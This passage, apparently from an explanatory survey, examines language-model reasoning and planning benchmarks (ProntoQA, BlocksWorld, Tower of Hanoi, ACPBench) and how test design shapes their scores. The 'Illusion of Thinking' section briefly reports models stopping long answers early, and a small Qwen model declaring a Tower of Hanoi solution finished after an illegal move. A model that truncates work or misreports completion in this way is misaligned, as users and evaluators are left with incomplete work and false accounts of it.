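Chain of thought scored only 90% on the new problems that took three to five steps, so the perfect scores on ProntoQA are probably partly due to its simple form. Every ProntoQA proof applies the same principle of logic repeatedly, and every rule follows one of a few sentence templates. Real arguments are rarely so uniform, and even finding the rules in ordinary prose can be hard.

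The search is also easy for a solver that works backwards. To find out whether Max is a rompus, it looks for rules about what makes something a rompus and finds only that tumpuses are rompuses. Only wumpuses are tumpuses, and Max is a wumpus, so the solver never considers the yumpus branch. In Saparov and He's single chains, each category has only one category directly below it, so the solver has nothing to choose between, apart from the distracting sentence. The greedy reasoning they found in 2022 failed on problems where working backwards removes most of the difficulty.

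ProntoQA therefore requires far less planning than the Game of 24, where a first step can go wrong in dozens of ways. It was a useful test when models often made mistakes on short chains, and its generator can still produce longer ones. But we can no longer use five-step problems to tell which of two strong models reasons better.

### Harder successors

In 2023 Saparov and a larger group of colleagues released ProntoQA-OOD, which covers more kinds of deduction. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution" and refers to testing models on proofs unlike the worked examples in the prompt, so that copying an example's structure is not enough. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) describes the dataset as extending ProntoQA to a complete set of deduction rules and to proofs that combine them. One addition is proof by contradiction, in which the solver assumes the opposite of a claim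 and shows that this leads to an impossibility. A model can't do this just by following a chain of categories, because it has to choose an assumption, work out its consequences and then discard it.

ProsQA, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), makes the search harder instead. It replaces the single chain with a network in which categories branch and rejoin, and its proofs take up to six steps. Many more rules apply at each point, and most lead away from the goal, like the yumpus rule in the opening example.

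They sorted complete written proofs into four groups: a shortest path to the right answer, a longer valid path, a path that uses a rule not in the prompt, and a valid path to the wrong category. This separates bad planning from bad deduction more clearly than a true-or-false score. Proofs from a small GPT-2 model trained to write chains of thought often fell into the last two groups. After starting down a wrong path, the model tended to make up a rule or end at an irrelevant conclusion, as InstructGPT had done with Alex.

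Their proposed remedy, Coconut, lets the model do some or all of its reasoning without words. The model feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word after each step. Hao and colleagues argue that one such state can represent several branches of reasoning at once, so the model need not commit to one too early. On ProsQA, Coconut produced more right answers than written chains of thought.

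The Coconut study also reports that Coconut reasoned correctly more often than the chain-of-thought model, but the comparison is uneven. The chain-of-thought model had to write out a whole valid path. When Coconut wrote only the end of a path, it got credit if any valid beginning could have led to that ending. When it wrote only an answer, a right answer counted as correct reasoning. The experiment is also small. According to *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), ProsQA has 17,886 training problems and 300 validation problems, and the original study trained its GPT-2 model only once.

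Researchers still use ProntoQA to study this kind of wordless reasoning. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model supervised only on its final answers did no better with internal steps than without them. A model whose internal steps were also supervised reached 97.4%, well above ordinary chain of thought. Neither model writes a proof that Saparov and He's program could check. The study instead measured how much of the explicit reasoning a second program could recover from the models' internal states. The program recovered more from the model with supervised steps.

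## How much of a score comes from the way the test is run?

OpenAI's o1-mini solved 48.3% of the BlocksWorld problems in Sys2Bench and 56.6% of those in PlanBench. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it solved every problem that needed two or four actions and 93.9% of those that needed six. Their problems were easier on the whole, since some PlanBench plans take 16 actions, but the researchers also allowed up to 40 tries per problem.

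GPT-4o's results on ProntoQA differ even more. Parashar and colleagues accepted 91.8% of its chains of reasoning. Yu and colleagues compared each proof with an expected text and accepted 47.8%.

### The number of tries

Under *any-of-n scoring*, one correct answer out of *n* is enough. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

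With a 5% chance per try, that gives 34% for 8 tries, 64% for 20 and 87% for 40.

The real gain is usually smaller, because a given model will fail some problems however often it tries. Any-of-n scoring is useful when someone has a validator and can collect 40 plans and keep the one that works. But it is a poor measure of how often a single answer is right.

Yu and colleagues sampled more answers for the longer BlocksWorld problems, and GPT-4o then scored higher on problems that take six actions than on those that take four. The last column of the table below gives the success rate per answer that would produce each score if all the problems in a group were equally hard.

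| Actions needed | Answers per problem | Solved by GPT-4o | Implied rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 29% |
| 4 | 20 | 23 of 42 (54.8%) | 3.9% |
| 6 | 40 | 67 of 99 (67.7%) | 2.8% |

On this rough calculation, the six-action problems were harder, but the extra tries more than made up for that. With 40 tries, GPT-4o would have solved about 80% of the four-action problems. Chance may also have contributed, because a difference of 13 percentage points between groups of this size is not statistically significant. Extra tries don't always make up for longer plans. With one example in the prompt, Llama 3 8B solved 28.6% of the four-action problems and 15.8% of the six-action problems.

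The number of tries also affects comparisons between methods. On the six-action problems, one version of Tree of Thoughts solved 8.1% when it ran once and 31.3% when it ran as many times as the model Yu and colleagues trained. RAP, the tree search that predicts the result of each action, solved 69.7%, apparently in a single run, while the trained model solved 78.4% with 40 tries. The trained model produced one solution in about 14 seconds, roughly 30 times as fast as RAP, but 40 solutions take 559 seconds, which is longer than RAP's 466.

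### Small tests and lucky runs

GPT-4o's score of 14 out of 15 (93.3%) is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 99%. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of problems grows, for a model that solves two thirds of them.

| Problems | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | two-action BlocksWorld group above | 42% to 85% |
| 45 | BlocksWorld tasks of Corrêa and colleagues | 52% to 79% |
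| 99 | six-action group above | 57% to 75% |
| 600 | PlanBench | 63% to 70% |

Running the same test again can also change the score. Llama 3 8B's scores on the two-action problems had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points over three repetitions.

*ReasonBENCH*, which first appeared in December 2025, measures this variation with 30 runs of each set-up. It covers ten prompting methods, twelve models and six tasks, including the Game of 24. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the best method beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so someone who ran each method once would have had almost a one in four chance of not seeing the better method win.

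The variation remained when the researchers set the *temperature* to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. They suggest that how providers process requests may be one cause. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the scores but didn't make them more stable. On the Game of 24, replacing the model's judgement of partial solutions with a perfect checker raised the scores and made them more stable.

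Differences between runs explained only about 1% of the variation in scores on individual problems. Most of the luck therefore seems to affect single problems rather than whole runs, so longer tests and repeated runs should average much of it out.

### Help from the test set-up

Some set-ups do part of the puzzle for the model. A simulator updated the Rubik's Cube, a program listed the legal steps in Countdown, and a checker reported wrong answers back to GPT-4.

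The examples in a prompt can also reveal how long the plan should be. Yu and colleagues normally showed the model solved BlocksWorld problems that took as many actions as the new one. They also tried examples that were two actions shorter:

| Method (Llama 3 8B) | New problem | Examples of the same length | Shorter examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one example | 4 actions | 28.6% | 9.5% |
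| Chain of thought, one example | 6 actions | 15.8% | 2.0% |
| RAP | 4 actions | 92.9% | 81.0% |
| RAP | 6 actions | 69.7% | 34.3% |

The length itself may have been a useful clue, or the longer examples may have taught the model more. Either way, a user with a new problem doesn't know the length of its shortest plan, so they can't choose examples of matching length.

At the other extreme, a program can do the whole search instead of the model. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had language models write two functions for each kind of puzzle. The *successor function* lists every state that one action can reach, and the *goal test* checks whether a state meets the goal. For the Game of 24, the successor function takes 4, 9, 10 and 13 and returns every list that a single operation can produce, and the goal test checks whether the only number left is 24. An ordinary search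 program then uses the two functions to look for a solution.

This approach solved 100% of the problems in four datasets, including the Game of 24, BlocksWorld and ProntoQA, with only a few model calls per dataset. Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of its Game of 24 puzzles when it kept five sets of numbers. It needs 11 calls per puzzle to propose steps and three more for every set it evaluates, which would total 176 calls if each proposal contained five steps.

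Katz and colleagues also point out that their method, unlike most prompting methods, can be both *sound* (every solution it returns is correct) and *complete* (it finds a solution whenever one exists). Both guarantees depend on correct code, and in the original experiments a person worked with the model until the code was right. Cao, Katz and colleagues later removed the need for that person in *Automating Thought of Search*.

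The 100% shows that models can express the rules of these puzzles as code, but not that they can search. The small size of the puzzles also helps. Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements when the arm is empty, so even a crude search finishes quickly, which it would not do with hundreds of blocks.

### What the extra computation buys

Parashar and colleagues counted the tokens that Llama 3.1 8B generated with four methods. Self-consistency used five chains of thought per problem.

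| Method | BlocksWorld: solved | BlocksWorld: tokens | Game of 24: solved | Game of 24: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 3.5% | 32,000 | 6% | 8,000 |
| Self-consistency | 4.5% | 170,000 | 6% | 40,000 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 13.9% | 1.1 million | 1% | 36 million |
| RAP | 46.8% | 490,000 | 1% | 15 million |

On the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts used 4,500 times as many tokens as chain of thought and solved fewer puzzles. On BlocksWorld, RAP used about 15 times as many tokens as chain of thought and solved 13 times as many problems. More computation can help, but only if the method suits the puzzle and the model.

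With the stronger GPT-4o, Tree of Thoughts solved 62% of 100 Game of 24 puzzles at a cost of around $60. The earlier *MDToC* study reported 88% for the same model and general method, so knowing both is not enough to determine the score.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles become hard enough. The claim attracted wide press coverage and an argument about whether the models or the tests had failed. The study used four puzzles:

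- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides on a line by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
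- In the blocks world, the solver combines two stacks into one, alternating between blocks from each.

This blocks world has room for only three stacks, so the simple recipe for ordinary BlocksWorld doesn't work.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each had a limit of 64,000 tokens and gave 25 answers per puzzle size. The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on easy problems. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored about zero on hard ones. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and both kinds had failed completely by 30 blocks in the blocks world. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had not reached the token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

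Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Models had to list every move, and one had stopped partway with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about ten tokens per move, eight disks need only 2,550 tokens, and 12 disks fit within a limit of 64,000. An early draft of the reply had calculated that the token limit would make seven or eight disks impossible, because it wrongly assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected the calculation and argued instead that the models were choosing to stop early.

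Shojaee and colleagues answered in a later version of their paper that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar failure by a small Qwen model on seven disks, which take at least 127 moves to solve. The model made 22 correct moves, then put a disk on a smaller one, and after 63 moves wrote that it had finished.

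The scoring rule is a better explanation for part of the collapse, because one wrong move fails the whole answer. Lawsen discusses a formula that others have used to argue that long answers must fail. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, the chance of *T* correct tokens in a row is *p*^*T*. With *p* at 99.9% and ten tokens per move, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
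|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.004% |

A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. Lawsen objects that the formula ignores a model's ability to notice and adapt to its limits. The formula also doesn't fit all the results. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point regardless of the number of disks, but Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and failed within 50 moves with 12 disks.

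Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to rule out unlucky sampling as the cause of the collapse. Accuracy still collapsed, and in the blocks world it did so with far fewer blocks. At four blocks, the model scored 44.1% with normal sampling and about 0% at temperature zero, a large effect for a setting that many papers mention only in an appendix.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study counted every such case as a failure. The later version uses only smaller cases. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

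Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and most of the answers were right. The trial was small, and the program is a standard textbook example. The results show that the models could write out the method, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves. For the blocks world, the complaint was that the prompt required the shortest solution while the checker accepted any valid one. The prompt in the later version no longer includes that requirement.

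In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, which avoids long outputs. Performance still fell sharply at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth without making progress.

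On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These cases are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and take one other pair across on each trip. Every actor is then always with the right agent, so the solver can ignore the rule and finish in 197 crossings. The number of people was a poor measure of difficulty, since the hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work.

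Later experiments try to separate knowing a method from carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping in the prompt. In one condition, the model sees only the current state and must give one move and the resulting state. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses at most eight disks, so that neither output limits nor impossible puzzles can explain a failure.

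These models' collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was therefore real, and the token limit was not its main cause. But later in 2025, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 actions for running a lift, which is longer than the shortest solution for ten disks, so the collapse did not reflect a permanent limit on plan length.

### How new is a new problem?

On a fixed public test, such as PlanBench or the usual hundred Game of 24 puzzles, a rising score could mean better planning, more exposure to the answers, or both.

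One way to check for contamination is to compare models with people on old and new versions of the same test. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 edition of a US mathematics exam than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse. The models may have seen the older questions in training, but the evidence is only indirect.

Generating new problems is less useful when the puzzles are small. If the goal fixes the place of every block and the names of the blocks don't matter, BlocksWorld has only 26 different problems with three blocks, 223 with four and 2,104 with five. A generator can easily produce a five-block problem that differs only in the blocks' names from one a model has already seen.

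Larger problems can be new but still solvable by a familiar method, such as the standard one for BlocksWorld. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains why Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Larger versions of River Crossing are probably rare online.

A model can also go wrong by relying on a familiar method. Parashar and colleagues checked how often models' moves on the Rubik's Cube matched popular sequences from online guides. The share was about 75% for GPT-4o, 90% for o1-mini and 20% for o1, and none of the three solved more than 0.6% of the cubes. They conclude that the models retrieve patterns instead of reasoning. The high shares do suggest recall, but o1 relied on these sequences least and did no better, and it would help to know how often correct solutions contain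 them.

A model may recognise a famous puzzle even when the names are disguised, so a puzzle with new rules and no published solution method is a stronger test.

### Checking a reported score

1. Which model produced the score, when, and with what limit on its output?
2. How many answers did it give per problem, and what picked out the right one?
3. How many problems were there, and did the researchers repeat the test?
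4. Did a program supply the next state, the legal moves or the search itself?
5. Did the examples in the prompt reveal the length or form of the solution?
6. Does every problem have a solution, and does the checker accept everything that the prompt allows?
7. Are the problems public, and does a well-known recipe solve them?
8. Did the competing methods get the same number of tries and a similar amount of computation?

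## Do good scores carry over to other planning tasks?

Few people need a computer to stack blocks or make 24, so a puzzle score is useful mainly if it predicts how well a model will plan when there are many rules, when it can't see the whole situation, or when no plan exists. The five puzzles have few rules and usually give the solver all the information, and the standard test sets contain only problems that have an answer.

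### The same models on blocks, trips and meetings

The simplest check is to give the same models several kinds of planning task, as Parashar and colleagues did in Sys2Bench. In its trip task, the model must plan a route through a list of cities, with a set number of days in each and a limited choice of flights. In its calendar task, the model must find a meeting time that suits everyone.

| Model | BlocksWorld | Trip | Calendar |
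|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.2% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, majority of five answers | 52.1% | 34.3% | 45.6% |
| o1-mini | 48.3% | 24.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, majority of five answers | 21.2% | 5.0% | 29.6% |

o1 did best on all three tasks and GPT-4o mini did worst, so BlocksWorld does separate strong models from weak ones. It is a poor guide to the two models in between. Llama was slightly ahead of o1-mini on BlocksWorld, but o1-mini solved almost twice as many calendar problems. Even o1, which solved nearly every BlocksWorld problem, failed on about four trips in ten and almost every Rubik's Cube.

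The calendar task differs from the others because nothing changes while the model works. The model only has to compare each possible time with each person's calendar, whereas in trip planning an early choice limits where the traveller can go next.

Scores also vary widely between puzzles that look alike. In *PuzzleJAX* (2025), o3-mini won every game of a sliding puzzle but only half its games of basic Sokoban.

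### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains. Three domains are standard in planning research: BlocksWorld, Gripper (a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms) and Logistics (trucks and a plane deliver packages). The researchers invented the other two, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in suitable beds, so these are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The model is given each task in plain English, and a program checks every action against a PDDL version that the model doesn't have access to.

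In the offline test, the model writes the whole plan at once. In the online test, it works as an agent that takes one action at a time and can request information, such as the current state. An illegal action ends the attempt, just as it would invalidate a written plan.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which were far from the newest in October 2026. The researchers excluded reasoning models because the methods they wanted to test were designed for ordinary ones. Offline, they compared a direct request with five more elaborate prompting strategies, including chain of thought and Tree of Thoughts. Online, they compared three agent designs. ReAct has the model write a thought before each step. Reflexion adds notes on badly formed requests, and Critic adds a second call to the model to review each action before it is taken. They ran every combination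 once on every task, for 1,800 attempts in all.

The best offline combination, GPT-4o with chain of thought, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%). The best online combination, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 16 (40%). These figures flatter the models because they are the best of many combinations, but the averages show a similar gap:

| Domain | Actions in the shortest plans | Solved offline | Solved online |
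|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 4–14 | 30.2% | 7.3% |
| Gripper | 5–29 | 46.4% | 37.5% |
| Logistics | 9–63 | 30.2% | 14.6% |
| Server traffic | 3–8 | 55.7% | 34.4% |
| Hospital beds | 2–11 | 27.6% | 11.5% |
| All | 2–63 | 38.0% | 21.0% |

Server traffic was the easiest domain offline and hospital beds the hardest, so the unfamiliar domains were not consistently harder. Plan length was also a poor guide to difficulty, since models solved the same share of BlocksWorld and Logistics tasks offline even though the Logistics plans were much longer.

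In principle, acting should never be harder than planning offline. An agent can make four requests to get the task overview, the objects, the available actions and the current state, which together contain everything the offline model sees. It can then work out a full plan and carry it out one action at a time. A ten-action plan would take 15 calls, including the four requests and a final call to announce that the agent has finished, and the limit would be 30. The environment is therefore not the reason the agents did worse.

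The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an illegal action. But offline models can't check the state at all, so a lack of checking doesn't explain the gap. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. That is plausible, but none of the three designs tested it by requiring the agent to write a full plan first. Adding a reviewer did not help. Illegal actions remained about as common, and 15% of attempts ran out of calls.

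Agents could see the full state whenever they asked, so the study provides little evidence about planning with partial information. Among the five puzzles, the closest evidence comes from a Rubik's Cube test in which Gao and colleagues showed the cube one corner at a time. GPT-5 could not solve it, even with a solver.

### When no plan exists

Ten of the 50 tasks have no solution. One BlocksWorld task, for example, asks for a circular tower, with A on B, B on C and C on A. In one Logistics task, the destination city has no truck. The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable, but the models correctly did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 were on a single Gripper task. In the offline attempts, no model identified an unsolvable BlocksWorld task. In 2024, o1-preview identified 27% of the unsolvable BlocksWorld problems in a test by Valmeekam and colleagues.

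A benchmark with only solvable problems can't show this weakness, because a model that never answers "impossible" is never marked wrong for it. The models wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of the 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, so on those tasks alone they would have seemed excellent at telling whether a problem has a solution.

Newer models do far better on a related test, *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026), which contains 1,000 everyday planning problems written in Bangla, such as drawing up rosters, choosing routes and sharing out supplies. In 256 of them, no plan meets all the conditions, often by a narrow margin. For example, a problem might require 187 units when only 186 are available. In the rest, the model has to find the best plan, not just a valid one.

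| Model | Solvable: correct plan | Solvable: called impossible | Impossible: recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "impossible" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no reasoning | 19.5% | 41.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 76.9% | 2.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82.7% | 2.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.4% | 0.8% | 99.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one impossible problem, where its plan went one taka over a budget of 61,799. Without reasoning, Qwen recognised most of the impossible problems but also gave up on two fifths of the solvable ones, which shows why a test needs both kinds. A much smaller Qwen model recognised 95.2% of the impossible problems after Masud and colleagues trained it on correct answers, but it had mostly learned to answer "impossible", which it did 90.9% of the time.

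These problems are not in PDDL, and two conflicting numbers are usually easier to spot than a goal that no sequence of actions can reach. But a circular tower is also easy to rule out, so the low detection rates in the agent study probably had more to do with its older models than with the difficulty of its tasks.

### A corridor with one box

Long plans may be difficult even when each step is obvious. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simplified version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, drawn in text characters and shown in four orientations.

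DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b did well in short corridors, but their accuracy fell once the solution took more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but they also think the main cause is miscounting, which is a simpler explanation. Small errors add up, as in the Tower of Hanoi. A model with a 2% chance of miscounting each square would count 25 squares correctly 60% of the time, but 100 squares only 13% of the time. The test measures counting far more than search, because the solver never has to choose between promising moves in a corridor.

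Planning tools helped the model only modestly. GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL and passed the description to a conventional planner. GPT-5-mini made only seven syntax errors in 320 attempts, but many of its descriptions apparently gave the wrong length, so the planner found correct plans for a different corridor. Monti and colleagues caution that success or failure in corridors may not carry over to richer planning tasks.

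### The questions behind a plan

A score for whole plans doesn't show which part of planning went wrong. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025; appeared at ICLR 2026) therefore tests eight kinds of question that planners have to answer, with 130 questions of each kind, drawn from 13 domains. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*) later gave the questions to newer open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-27B.

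| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this action change? | 78% | 89% | 76% |
| Which action brings the goal closer? | 55% | 80% | not listed |
| Which fact can never become true? | 32% | 66% | 57% |
| Which fact must become true on the way to the goal? | 29% | 56% | 54% |
| Which steps of this plan are unnecessary? | 54% | 46% | not listed |
| Which actions are legal now? | 25% | 44% | 39% |
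| Which step of this plan is the first illegal one? | 62% | 26% | 93% |
| Which action can never become legal? | 1% | 12% | 7% |

Kokel and colleagues report that, with a few exceptions, every model scored below 65%. Excluding the first question in the table, only six of the 77 scores for the 11 larger models were above 65%, and all six came from reasoning models.

A planner needs a list of legal actions at every step, which makes the low scores for producing one look especially bad. These scores partly reflect strict scoring, since one missing or extra action makes the whole answer wrong. With partial credit, o1-preview's score would rise from 44% to 57%. When o1-preview failed to identify the first illegal step, it was off by one in 86% of cases, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. In those cases, it had probably found roughly where the fault was and then miscounted.

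Huang and colleagues asked whether one general planning ability could explain such uneven scores. They compared statistical models in which a language model has one or more abilities (θ) and each question has a matching difficulty (*b*) for each ability. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns the difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first part is 95% and the second 20%, the chance of a correct answer is only 19%.

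Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which concerns single steps, such as what an action changes. They hardly improved the second, which concerns everything that could happen later, such as which facts can never become true. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true, its score on that question rose from 57% to 70%. When Qwen had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program, much as GPT-5-mini had done with the corridors.

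The usual BlocksWorld setup requires a solver to make legal moves and keep track of the blocks, but not to work out what can never happen. A model could therefore do very well on BlocksWorld and still be weak at that. However, Huang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the strongest models of 2026 may not have this weakness.

### How this fits with the best BlocksWorld scores

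In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many competition-style tasks as the best conventional planner. The weaker results above came from older or smaller models that usually had less room to reason.

| Study | Example of a model tested | Output limit in tokens | What the model had to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65,536 for reasoning | any valid plan |
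| Monti and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 32,768 | the exact shortest plan |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, offline | GPT-4o | 4,096 | any valid plan |
| Kokel and colleagues | o1-preview | 1,000 for most models | answers to single questions |

Model generation probably matters most in the agent study. The models it tested also did badly on BlocksWorld, so their results don't show that a strong BlocksWorld planner fails on other planning tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7% overall on the Bangla problems, which shows that a recent model can follow many practical rules at once.

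The 1,000-token output limit in ACPBench Hard probably lowered the scores of some reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 scored lower than DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, on six of the eight kinds of question. The limit could easily have cut off R1's chain of thought.

Task format also has a large effect on scores. DeepSeek V3 averaged 39% on ACPBench Hard when it read the problems in English and 47% when it also had the PDDL. Huang and colleagues asked models to identify an action that could never become legal. The models succeeded 69% of the time when they could choose from a list, but only 3% of the time when they had to name one themselves.

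These differences can't explain everything, because scores also vary within a single study. Under the same conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved less than half as many tasks in Sokoban as in BlocksWorld. In Sokoban, a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and no simple method works. On one set of questions in *PetriBench* (2026) about how systems change, the accuracy of another recent model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 94.5% on easy problems to 60% on hard ones at a high reasoning setting.

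### Puzzle scores and working agents

No published study seems to have measured how well scores on the five puzzles predict agents' performance on practical work. The closest evidence is in *APTBench* (2025), which compared general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with agent benchmarks that involve fixing software, using a command line and serving customers. Most of the correlations were weak, and many were negative.

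Strong models often have similar scores on the general tests, so small differences in how their developers trained them for agent work can reverse their ranking on agent tasks. Such a reversal doesn't mean that skill at mathematics makes a model a worse agent. A comparison across many generations of models could mislead in the opposite direction, because newer models tend to be better at both puzzles and practical work. The two sets of scores would rise together even if skill at stacking blocks didn't help an agent succeed.

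## Do language models truly plan?

People who disagree about whether language models "truly plan" often agree about the scores. The phrase can mean any of three things:

1. The model produces valid plans for problems it has not seen before.
2. It finds those plans by representing the states that its actions would lead to and looking ahead to the goal.
3. Its plans come with a guarantee of correctness.

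A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A lookup table with a checked plan for every three-block problem always gives a correct answer to those problems without looking ahead. People look ahead but make mistakes, even on small BlocksWorld problems. A classical planner that searches systematically meets all three standards if it has time to finish.

The three claims also need different evidence. A validator's verdicts on newly generated problems are enough to test the first. The second is about how the model arrives at a plan, so scores are only indirect evidence for it. The third needs a proof about the method, which no score can replace. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks it attempted, but a system that fails 6% of such tasks would have about a one in 16 chance of doing the same.

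### Approximate retrieval

The best-known sceptic is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group built PlanBench. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that models produce plans by *approximate retrieval*. On this view, a model reconstructs something similar to what it saw in training and adapts it to the new problem without checking that the result works. In Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates asked this may have had to work out the answer, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied interview questions.

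Much of the evidence comes from disguised problems. Without an example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of PlanBench's 600 ordinary BlocksWorld problems but none of the disguised ones, called Mystery BlocksWorld.

Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish knowing about a task from planning it. A model can list everything a wedding needs, and people who don't have to carry out the list may mistake it for a plan. The hard part is making the steps fit together when they interfere with each other. For example, putting block A on block B too early prevents moving B onto C. They examined several papers that credited models with planning and found that the tasks either had no such conflicts or left a person to resolve them.

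A more theoretical argument is that a planner searches for longer when a problem is harder, whereas a model spends about the same amount of computation on each token whatever the problem. But a model can spend more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues respond in a footnote that chain of thought changes the original prompt. That was a fair point when a person had to supply the worked examples, but it applies poorly to reasoning models, which write the extra text themselves.

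They also saw no reason to expect useful self-criticism from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers. Developers have since trained reasoning models to check and revise their work, so the early failures are weak evidence of what such training can achieve.

### Models that guess and programs that check

The 2024 paper is more positive about models than its title suggests. It proposes *LLM-Modulo*, a loop in which the model suggests plans and outside critics test them. In the three-block problem where C is on A, the model might begin by picking up A. A validator program would reject that step because A is not clear, the loop would add the criticism to the prompt, and the model would try again. Other critics, some of whom can be people, can check preferences that are harder to formalise. The model can also translate plans between formats and help an expert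 write the problem description that the validator uses.

This division of labour guarantees that every plan the system returns is correct, because a sound validator has approved it. The model alone offers no such guarantee, but the system can find a plan only if the model proposes a correct one. For example, feedback from VAL helped GPT-4 correct most of its failed plans in ordinary BlocksWorld, but very few in Mystery BlocksWorld.

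The guarantee also covers only the problem as written. If the description gives a corridor the wrong length, as GPT-5-mini's descriptions sometimes did, a validator will approve a plan that fits that length, even if the plan fails in the actual corridor.

The two camps hardly differ on this third claim. Corrêa and colleagues reach much more favourable conclusions about models, but they agree that a model alone offers no guarantee.

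### How far did worked examples carry?

Chain of thought seemed to offer a way around these limits, because a model shown a general method on a few examples might learn it and apply it to any problem. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024), from the same group, tested this on BlocksWorld by varying how general the examples were and how large the new problems were.

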